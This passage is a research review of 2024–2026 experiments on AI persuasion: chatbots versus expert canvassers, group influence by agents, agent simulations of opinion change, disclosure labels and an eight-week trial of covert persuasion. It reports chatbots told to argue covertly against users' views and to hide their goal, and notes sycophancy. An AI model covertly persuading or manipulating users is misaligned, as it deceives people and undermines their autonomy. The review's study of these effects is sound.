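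In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that the study substantially overstates this result, because donations of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real giving. The objection has some force, since the firm's donors had given an average of about £36 each over the years. A canvasser's skill may lie in persuading strangers to give that much or to sign up for regular payments, which is a different task from getting a few more pence out of someone. Still, both sides had the same task, and the canvassers had strong reasons to try.

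The experiment provides weaker evidence about why Claude did better. Targets rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven ways to encourage giving, and Claude scored higher on all 14. Its largest lead was in helping people form a concrete plan to donate, although its instructions mentioned only the effects of donations. Claude may have used all seven methods well, or targets who liked the conversation may have given Claude high marks for everything. In the second case, the ratings cannot show which method worked.

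### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the targets to a follow-up survey, typically about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those with the canvassers.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

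The AI's effect had shrunk by about 85% and the human persuaders' by about 95%. The AI's lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. Targets from the donation experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children, but the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect.

A lasting change of nearly two points from one 14-minute chat is small but not negligible, especially since targets had months of exposure to news and other people's opinions before the follow-up. This result is less secure than the rest of the evidence because the researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and it included only targets who chose to return.

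A single follow-up cannot show how fast the effect faded. It might have mostly disappeared within a week, or lasted for months and then declined. The difference would matter to a campaign that contacts voters a few days before an election. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, since people who use chatbots may return to the same subject many times.

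Changes in other beliefs may last longer. Linch mentions an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Two months is much shorter than ten, so the results do not necessarily conflict. A specific flaw in a conspiracy theory may also be easier to remember than a list of arguments about the pension age.

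### How the rules may have favoured the AI

The ban on pasting matters because the AI's lead depended on throughput. It kept out AI-written text, but it also stopped debaters from using paragraphs they had written themselves. Elite debaters had three weeks and eight paid hours to prepare for ten known policies. With a file of ready-made arguments, they could have sent 200 words in a few seconds, perhaps after adapting a sentence or two to the target. Instead they had to type everything from scratch, and could not start until the target had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down. Because the experts lost while typing each message live, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap they could have closed with prepared text.

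The restriction to text raises a similar problem. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater who took 95 seconds to type 54 words could have said well over 200 in that time. An AI could not speak much faster and still be understood. If the AI leads because it writes more words in the same time, its lead should be much smaller in a spoken conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that speech would help humans much. They cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and in which attentive, non-judgmental listening added nothing to persuasion over video. These studies tested whether a human face and manner are persuasive in themselves. Only a spoken contest between people and AI would show what happens when both sides can produce words at the same rate.

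The persuaders and targets were also strangers, so neither the canvassers nor the AI started with the trust that a friend or doctor would have. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the target already knows, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the groups tested.

Finally, every target was a paid volunteer. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that such experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have agreed to be attentive and probably do not hold their views very strongly. Since the human persuaders faced the same volunteers, this mainly casts doubt on the size of the effects rather than on who won. But it may have helped the AI more than the humans. A participant paid by the hour has a reason to finish a 294-word message, whereas an unpaid reader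 on a phone might give up after the first 54 words. Even if people held such conversations unpaid, the AI's long messages may lose more of their effect outside the experiment than a canvasser's short ones.

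## Groups that mix several people and agents, 2024 to 2026

In the contests with expert persuaders, each target talked with one partner at a time. People in a forum or a meeting hear from several others, and agents are cheap enough to run that some of these may be agents. A group can influence a person in ways that a single partner can't, because its members may form a majority and the person may hear the same view repeatedly from different sources. Agents that run on the same model may also sound alike before any conversation starts.

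### What several agents add to one

In a classic experiment from around 1950, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people a question with an obvious answer after everyone else in the room had, on his instructions, given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in 37% of trials, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026).

People may follow a majority because they want to fit in or because they take agreement as evidence. Agreement among agents is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Three copies of a model that agree are hardly better evidence than one copy, since they learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

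Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same. Ninety-three adults discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents that they knew were AI. A single agent presented all the arguments, while multiple agents took turns presenting the same set. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

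When the agents disagreed with them, people facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' side on a six-point scale, while people facing one agent moved 0.16 points away. Five agents did not move people further than three did, and more participants rejected their arguments. These results are tentative because each condition had only about 30 people, and the gap between one agent and three appeared for video games but not for cars. The comparison with five agents is even harder to interpret because participants in that condition were about seven years younger on average, and younger people were more easily influenced.

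Agreement among agents also affects how much people rely on them. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied too much on unanimous advisers, and a single dissenter reduced this. The advisers were different prediction programs, with GPT-4o wording their explanations. Their agreement was therefore at least some evidence that they were right, and better evidence than agreement among agents that share a model.

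### Describing the same shape for 40 rounds

Neither experiment let people talk with each other. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues varied the share of agents in mixed groups of 24 players. They recruited 127 people from Chinese universities and screened them for their English. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a Chinese model that can interpret images.

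In each round, the software paired the players at random, and both players in a pair described the same abstract shape in one English sentence. The shape was a tangram, a figure made from seven flat pieces, and it stayed the same for all 40 rounds. After both had submitted, each player saw the other's sentence and a similarity score. The score set their pay for the round, from a loss of 1 yuan to a gain of 2.

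A program computed the score by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the two lists matched. Identical sentences score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. A player who writes "a rabbit sitting up" therefore earns little with a partner who writes "a person bowing". Both may adjust their next description, and because partners change every round, one description can spread through the group.

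The researchers didn't ask anyone to persuade others. They told the agents to earn as many points as possible, and people had the same incentive. A person who switches from "rabbit" to "triangles" may still think the shape looks like a rabbit and write "triangles" only to earn points. The game therefore measures influence over a shared way of speaking, not persuasion of the kind studied in the quiz or the policy debates. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group, if any.

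| Share of agents | People | Agents | Average rounds a person spends with an agent | Agreement in the last round | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 5 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 14 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 21 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 31 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Agreement here is the average similarity between players' descriptions, across all pairs of players. It rose slightly when the group included a few agents, fell when agents made up a third or half of the group, and recovered when they made up three quarters.

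#### Who moved towards whom

Chen and colleagues measured how far each player's descriptions moved, from first to last, towards the other side's average starting point. In the group with three agents, the agents moved 0.82 towards the people and the people moved 0.58 towards the agents, but with so few agents the difference was not significant. With eight or more agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them.

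According to the researchers, a few agents adapt to the people around them and help a human description spread. With more agents, the group has two competing descriptions of the shape, and neither side fully adopts the other's. When agents are a large majority, people adopt the agents' description.

The agents had two advantages. Their first descriptions were much more alike than people's, and the agents changed their descriptions less from round to round. Someone who meets three agents in a row may read about triangles and squares three times, whereas three people might offer a rabbit, a dancer and a teapot. This repetition can make the description look like the safest choice even if no single agent is convincing.

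The groups also agreed on different kinds of words. The final vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group of three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group of 18. Another model rated from 0 to 1 how far each description compared the shape to something real. The average was 0.80 for the group of three and 0.05 for the group of 18.

Chen and colleagues also write that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This measure already adjusts for the number of agents, so 50% would mean an equal contribution per head, and 60.7% means that each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person.

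#### One group for each share

The percentages are less precise than they look. The participants in all the conditions add up to 127, so Chen and colleagues ran only one group of 24 for each condition. Even two all-human groups might differ considerably by chance, if one found a memorable description in the third round and the other stayed split between two. The significance tests cannot rule this out, because they compare individual players, whose descriptions depend on each other.

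The 8.0% rise is especially uncertain for this reason. The drop in the middle is better supported because it appeared with both eight and twelve agents. Agreement also seems to have stayed low in two further groups of eight agents with slightly different instructions.

The recovery at 75% is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it may mostly reflect agents agreeing with one another. A group of 24 with 18 agents has 276 possible pairs, of which 153 are two agents, 108 are an agent and a person, and only 15 are two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pairs of agents averaged 0.85 and all other pairs 0.57. The group would score about 0.725, the published figure, even though people agreed with their partners less than in the all-human group. Chen and colleagues subtract each player's usual similarity to the others but then add back the group's average, so the correction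 cancels out in the group's score. The people did move towards the agents, but there were only six of them.

#### More stubborn, more accommodating and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues ran three variations with eight agents and 16 people. They told one set of agents to imitate their partner's phrasing and another to keep their own. A third set ran on a smaller version of the same model.

| Agents | Agreement | Influence on ideas relative to words |
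|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| More accommodating | No significant change | 0.34 |
| More stubborn | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The last column is the agents' contribution to the group's underlying ideas (such as an animal or an arrangement of triangles) divided by their contribution to the group's vocabulary. A value above 1 means the agents shaped the ideas more than the words.

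Stubborn agents made agreement harder to reach but had more influence over what the group's descriptions were about. Accommodating agents had much less of that influence and did not clearly help the group agree. With the smaller model, agreement was higher than in the all-human group. The researchers attribute this to the model's inconsistency, since people have no stable description to move towards when agents keep changing theirs, and so settle on one among themselves. If that is right, a more capable model can reduce a group's agreement. But each row again comes from a single group, so the comparison needs repeating.

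#### What people thought of their partners

After the game, people looked back at nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Their ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale for partners they took for AI. In the group with 18 agents, the gap reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. But people in this group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people were conforming rather than being persuaded.

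That fits a game that rewards matching, but the reversal comes from only six people. In the other groups, as in the debates with GPT-4, people guessed while looking at the description, so their reactions may have shaped their guesses rather than the other way around.

### Agents that help a discussion along

An agent can also change a group discussion without taking a side. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that raises arguments nobody has mentioned. They ran two preregistered trials in the UK, with 1,786 people in July 2024 and 2,611 in December. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts, picked a missing one at random, and posted it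 in the form "Have you considered...?"

The bot was always called Alex, but the researchers varied its label. The table shows how many different arguments the people in each group made on average, excluding the bot's messages.

| Label | July 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | Not tested | 16.4 |
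| Alex (AI Moderator) | Not tested | 16.6 |

Both moderator versions significantly increased the number of arguments each person made. The versions posing as an ordinary participant did so only in July. Groups gained roughly one or two arguments, fewer than the three the bot supplied, so people may simply have been responding to its suggestions. The researchers say the bot's messages may also have prompted new ideas, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

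The bot did not make participation more even or make people feel that the discussion was open to a wider range of viewpoints. In December, people in every version with the bot felt that members had a less equal chance to contribute, and in three of the four they found the discussion less representative. The bot interrupted every three minutes, which takes up attention in a ten-minute chat, and it ignored what people were discussing.

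Vuk and colleagues conclude that disclosing the AI made no significant difference. However, the estimated effect of the moderator labelled as AI was about a third smaller than that of the unlabelled one, so disclosure may have weakened it modestly. Some people may also have guessed that the unlabelled moderator was a bot, since it used the same phrase three times. The labelled moderator still worked. People may be more willing to consider an argument when an AI asks them to than to adopt the AI's position. The trials did not measure opinion change as a main outcome, so they do not show whether the extra arguments persuaded anybody.

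#### Helping a group find the right answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 414 participants in 138 groups of three a task with a correct answer. Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job, meaning the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member privately saw two more, so the group together held ten per candidate. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, and they could identify the best one only by sharing what they knew.

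A third of the groups had no AI facilitator. In another third, each member received private messages from one, and in the rest, one facilitator wrote to the whole group. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an overlooked alternative. It then wrote the highest-scoring type of message if the score was above 70 out of 100. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

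Without help, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly (32.6%). With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The odds ratio is 2.69, with an interval from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large.

It is less clear how the facilitator helped. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and each then earned an extra $1.50. A member who disagreed with the other two therefore had nothing to gain by holding out. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in facilitated groups. Some of the improvement may come from getting the third member to agree after two had found the answer.

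The private facilitator fits this explanation best. Groups that had it revealed an average of 1.9 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, hardly more than the 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed 2.3, a significant increase, so they also had more information about that candidate.

Groups sent about as many messages as before and shared the talking about as unevenly, although one of the facilitator's jobs was to draw out quiet members. People found the task just as demanding and rated their group's discussion about the same. They preferred the shared facilitator to the private one on seven of eight questions.

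A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025), had found no such benefit. In it, 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, with information split among them in a similar way. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator did better because it also addressed information overload and early agreement. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in model, task and group size, and neither tested the three kinds of message separately.

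### Whether agents can stand in for the people

Human players are expensive and slow to recruit, so researchers would like to use agents in their place in opinion-change games. In the student diet games, all-agent groups settled on different diets from all-human groups, but those agents did not represent particular people.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, made a much closer comparison. They collected discussions among 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics such as whether angels are real or euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, then talked with each of the other three members for four minutes. Before each chat, both partners wrote a short public post about their view. At the end, everyone privately rated their agreement again. Participants earned a flat $10 an hour, with no bonus for changing their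 view or agreeing.

The researchers then replaced each person with an agent. Each agent received the person's demographic details, first rating, reasons for that rating and first public post. The agents then held the rest of the discussion among themselves. Each group of agents started from the same opinions as a real group, so any difference between the two groups at the end comes from how they discussed and changed those opinions.

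The agents came to agree with each other more than the people did. Chuang and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation of the ratings in each group, which is roughly how far a typical member is from the group's average. In private ratings, it fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 points among agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In public posts, it fell by 0.08 points among people and 0.18 points among agents, a small difference compared with the published margins of error.

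People tended to move towards their partner's view, and agents did the same but more strongly. One person began certain that mainstream news organisations do a bad job and was still calling them biased in the last round. The corresponding agent said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. GPT-4o yielded in much the same way when it argued with single opponents, and in an all-agent group every partner yields as readily.

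For comparison, the researchers fitted an older formula, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each new opinion is a weighted average:

new opinion = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × partner's opinion

For private opinions, the best-fitting value of w was about 0.92, so people gave their partners very little weight. For example, someone at 2 whose partner stands at 5 would move to 0.92 × 2 + 0.08 × 5 = 2.24. Even so, the formula predicted that public opinions would converge by 0.37 points, when they actually converged by only 0.08. Averaging always pulls two opinions together, but real people sometimes keep their opinions or move further apart.

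#### Training agents on real discussions

Further training on the human discussions improved Llama and two other small models. After this training, the spread in Llama's private ratings fell by 0.06 points, close to the fall of 0.10 among people. The gains carried over to topics outside the training data, which matters because simulations are most useful where no human data exist.

Chuang and colleagues report that the trained agents still did not match people well in how individuals updated their opinions. For a study of who is persuadable, this matters more than whether the group's overall convergence matches, because a group of agents can converge as much as a human group does while different members change their minds.

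#### Agents don't always agree

In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) also found that groups made up only of agents consistently converged in repeated debates. They attribute this to the agents' preference for opinions that agreed with the way the discussion was framed, rather than a tendency to accept whatever they heard. Fallacious arguments helped to change the agents' opinions. If the framing decides which side wins, rewording the question could reverse the result.

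Agents' beliefs about each other may add to the effect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave in to a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4% of the time when it consisted of other AIs in a setting that contrasted AIs with humans. The four-point increase is small, but it applies at every exchange in a simulation.

Agents do not always reach agreement. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents chose between red and blue, and each saw only its neighbours' choices. In most games, half the agents preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 agreed within 50 rounds, each agent earned 20p if the group chose its preferred colour and 15p if it chose the other. Otherwise, no agent earned anything.

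Six open models (those with downloadable weights) reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%), while people in comparable experiments had succeeded 18% to 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. ChatGPT 5.6-sol succeeded in 129 of 180 games (71%). The gap between it and the open models is larger in the six conditions that all the models played, where the open models succeeded in 2 of 1,080 games. Most of their successes came in games where agents could message the whole network, and ChatGPT did not play those games.

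ChatGPT followed the majority of its neighbours more readily and shared more information about the colours around it. But it never succeeded when the agents were in tight clusters and could not send messages. The agents in each cluster could settle on a colour and then have little reason to change.

These failures are compatible with the excessive agreement in *DEBATE*. In the colour game, a single holdout among 36 agents counted as failure, whereas *DEBATE* recorded any narrowing of opinions. The game also gave each agent a stated preference and a reward for getting its way, while the agents in *DEBATE* had only a description of a person's views.

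#### What this means for simulated opinion games

Whether simulated agents reach agreement may reflect the chosen model more than human behaviour. In the colour game, agents almost always failed with an open model but often succeeded when ChatGPT replaced it. Researchers can guard against this by first running the simulation on a game that people have already played, and by repeating it with several models and wordings. If the simulation is meant to show which people change their minds, it needs to match more than the average outcome.

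Agents that stand in for people but change their opinions too easily also distort tests of persuasion. A persuader that easily sways these agents may do much worse with people, and the ranking of two persuaders could change if one relies on a weakness that only agents have. Simulations are more reliable for finding faults in a game's instructions or software than for estimating how many people the game will persuade.

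Replacing one person with an agent may be easier than replacing a whole group. In Chuang and colleagues' study, agents made smaller errors when they were given the real conversation so far and asked only for the next message or rating than when they continued from their own earlier messages. An agent that fills in for a missing player would mostly respond to what real people had written. But the other players would also respond to the agent, and in the description game, making a third of the players agents was enough to disrupt the group's agreement.

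## What the games leave out, tested in 2026

In most of the games so far, the targets had agreed to a conversation, the researchers had picked the subject, and a partner was waiting for a reply. Outside a game, people can ignore a message or never bring the subject up, and they form their own beliefs about who or what they are talking to. Several 2026 experiments changed these conditions. In the longest, covert persuasion over eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive chat.

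### Whether people argue back

Salvi and colleagues could not tell whether thinking their opponent was an AI made people easier to persuade, or whether being persuaded made them think their opponent was an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung that set this belief in advance.

Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

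Tomaino suggests that people get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind, and see little point in trying with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as hard-coded. Arguing back strengthens a person's existing view because the person comes up with reasons for it. Salvi and colleagues suspected a similar effect when people who debated each other became more entrenched.

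Three variations support this explanation. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage when participants read a message that they could not answer.

The belief that models never change position is often wrong, since GPT-4o readily gave ground in the debates run by Jiang and colleagues.

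If Tomaino is right, being recognised as an AI should have helped agents little in the diet game or the timed debates, where everyone was trying to persuade. It could have helped more in the contests that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, where the targets weren't trying to persuade anyone and may have stopped arguing once they suspected they were talking to an AI.

Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and some evidence conflicts with them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on a study in which talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised that it was an AI. Both results could be right. Someone defending morning exercise can always think of another reason, while someone defending a conspiracy theory against specific evidence may have little to reply with, whether a person or an AI is asking.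 This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require running the same experiment on both kinds of topic.

### What a label changes

Regulators have mostly responded to persuasive AI by requiring labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) found mixed evidence on labels. In one experiment, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, disclosure made little difference when the messages matched the reader's personality. But several of the negative effects in the survey were on how people rated a message or its source, and people can rate an argument lower and still change their minds because of it.

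In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Among participants who saw a label saying that an AI or a human wrote the message, 94.6% believed the label. Even so, the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they found the message or whether they intended to share it.

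Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026 they recruited 1,500 UK adults and had each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the on-screen information differed.

| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
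|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label made practically no difference. The researchers had decided in advance to treat an effect under 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and their data ruled out anything larger. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In all three groups, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had done so, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

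The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when a label corrects someone who thought they were talking to a person. Tomaino's results suggest that such a label might even make the chatbot more persuasive, because the person would stop arguing. The label might also end the conversation, as it did with one viewer of the YouTube account that identified itself as an AI.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose roughly halved the shift. Participants who saw the disclosure said they had argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were no angrier. The disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have mattered more than learning which side it was on, but the design can't separate the two effects.

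The disclosure may have reduced the chatbot's effect by somewhat more than half, because the experiment lacked a control group that faced no persuasion. If ratings would have risen by 2 points without persuasion, for example, the disclosure cut the effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%. The researchers chose policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade, so 12.6 points is not a typical effect.

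Other warnings about a chatbot's motives seem to work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the chat gave people some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. They found that portraying the model as politically biased made it less persuasive, which meant the warning helped preserve mistaken beliefs. A warning that makes people doubt everything a chatbot tells them will also lead them to reject some accurate information.

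Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, which is the kind of disclosure that had no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest also disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions, modelled on EU rules that make political advertisers name their sponsors. They acknowledge that this depends on campaigns being honest about their instructions, and argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

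### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments put people into a conversation about the disputed subject, but Kalla's trial let participants bring it up themselves. The trial randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

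Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Expressing effects in standard deviations, the typical distance from the average, allows comparisons between scales of different lengths. If ratings on a 0-to-100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, the covert chatbot would have moved people by about 1 point and the open conversation by about 11. A person in the middle of the group would move past about 1% of the others after covert persuasion and 14% after the open conversation.

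Kalla also expresses the effects as 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. The second figure is surprisingly high, because if ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves at most about 14% of people across any dividing line. Many participants may have started close to the line, or their answers to this question may have changed more than their overall attitudes did.

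In the open conversation, one direct attempt at persuasion moved these participants about as far as chatbots had moved people in earlier experiments. The participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, which makes the small effect of covert persuasion more informative.

If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, too few to reliably distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be as high as 0.12, which would still be only a third of the open conversation's effect.

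#### Rare exposure or covertness

The covert chatbot may have had such a small effect because few people raised the policy with it or because covert arguments are weak, and the averages are compatible with either explanation. The table lists hypothetical shares of people who discussed the policy and how large the effect on them must have been in each case, assuming the chatbot had no effect on anyone else.

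| Share who discussed the policy | Effect on those people, in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |

If only one person in ten brought up the policy, covert persuasion worked about as well as open persuasion on the people it reached, and its smaller overall effect is almost entirely due to reaching so few people. If everyone brought up the policy, exposure explains very little of the difference.

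In a trial of this kind, the covert chatbot behaves like the unmodified one until someone mentions the policy, so the people who mention it should be similar in both groups. Comparing these people's final attitudes between the groups would show how well the covert arguments worked on those who encountered them. Adding a third group, whose chatbot argues openly whenever the topic comes up, would show how much covertness itself matters.

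Covertness probably accounts for some of the gap, because a chatbot hiding its purpose can't spend ten minutes listing facts about a tax when the user wanted help with a budget. Timing may also have contributed. The open conversation came at the end, while some of the covert arguments may have come weeks before the final survey, and their effects may have partly worn off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained after a month.

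Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion hardly depends on why the effect was small, since rare exposure limits real campaigns too. But if rare exposure was the main reason, the result extends less well to subjects that people ask about every day, on which the same chatbot would be more dangerous.

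### Influence without an instruction to persuade

A chatbot can also change people's views when nobody has told it to. In late 2021 and early 2022, more than 3,000 people discussed climate change or Black Lives Matter with GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers were studying how GPT-3 treated people from different backgrounds, but University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that participants' views on climate change shifted.

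Such influence is not necessarily bad, since someone may change their mind because they learned how a policy works. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging it against deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens state their views before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing it in small groups and questioning competing experts. The researchers argue that if chatbots move people in the same direction as this process does, that is some evidence that the chatbots' influence is legitimate.

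Researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. They then had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed one of the topics with a model instructed to act as a discussion partner. The others chatted about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had one said it had changed their views.

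Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This relationship was statistically significant for both the chatbot questions and the other policy questions. It was not significant in the travel group, but that group was only a third as large, so a similar pattern would have been harder to detect.

Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that the shifts did not come from people thinking about the issue on their own. The travel group is a poor test of that, because its members had no particular reason to think about the issue after rating it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a more suitable control group, whose members recorded a short statement of their own views on feminism. The other participants spoke about feminism with a version of GPT-4o that held an opinion but was not instructed to persuade.

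In the deliberative polls, participants' views moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chats, views were slightly more spread out than before, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties had not clearly changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. Citizens in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them, while a model may tell each user some of what they want to hear.

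The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users liked some much more than others. That is reassuring for anyone worried about one company's model pushing an unusual view, but if the models share a bias, switching to another chatbot won't correct it. The models might also match the deliberative polls because they learned from the same kind of expert writing that went into the briefing material. In that case, the match would show agreement with experts more than good reasoning by users.

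The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that around one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information at the last general election, and finds little evidence that this makes people less informed. These results concern chatbots as companies normally supply them, so we can infer little from them about a model instructed to favour one side.

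### Whether the results carry over to politics

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that building a persuasive system is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The few available figures support the point about attention. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbot in the 2026 US midterms responded to its text messages. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), which summarises a news feature in *Science*, gives a lower figure, with 73 of 8,000 people willing to talk politics with an AI.

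Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply. Even if all 1,700 had conversations as effective as the open one in Kalla's trial, which had a 21-point effect, only about 360 would change their answer, or 0.36% of those contacted. If the rate were 73 in 8,000 instead of 1.7%, about 190 would. Both estimates are generous, because answering a text message involves much less than a full conversation, and part of the effect would fade before election day.

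Low response rates limit any campaign, though, including one with human canvassers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with traditional campaign methods, counting both the cost of getting people to receive a message and the chance that they accept it. Simon reports its estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for traditional methods. A saving of between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than one might expect from a program that can talk to thousands of people at once, because cheaper conversation does little to reduce the cost of finding people to talk to.

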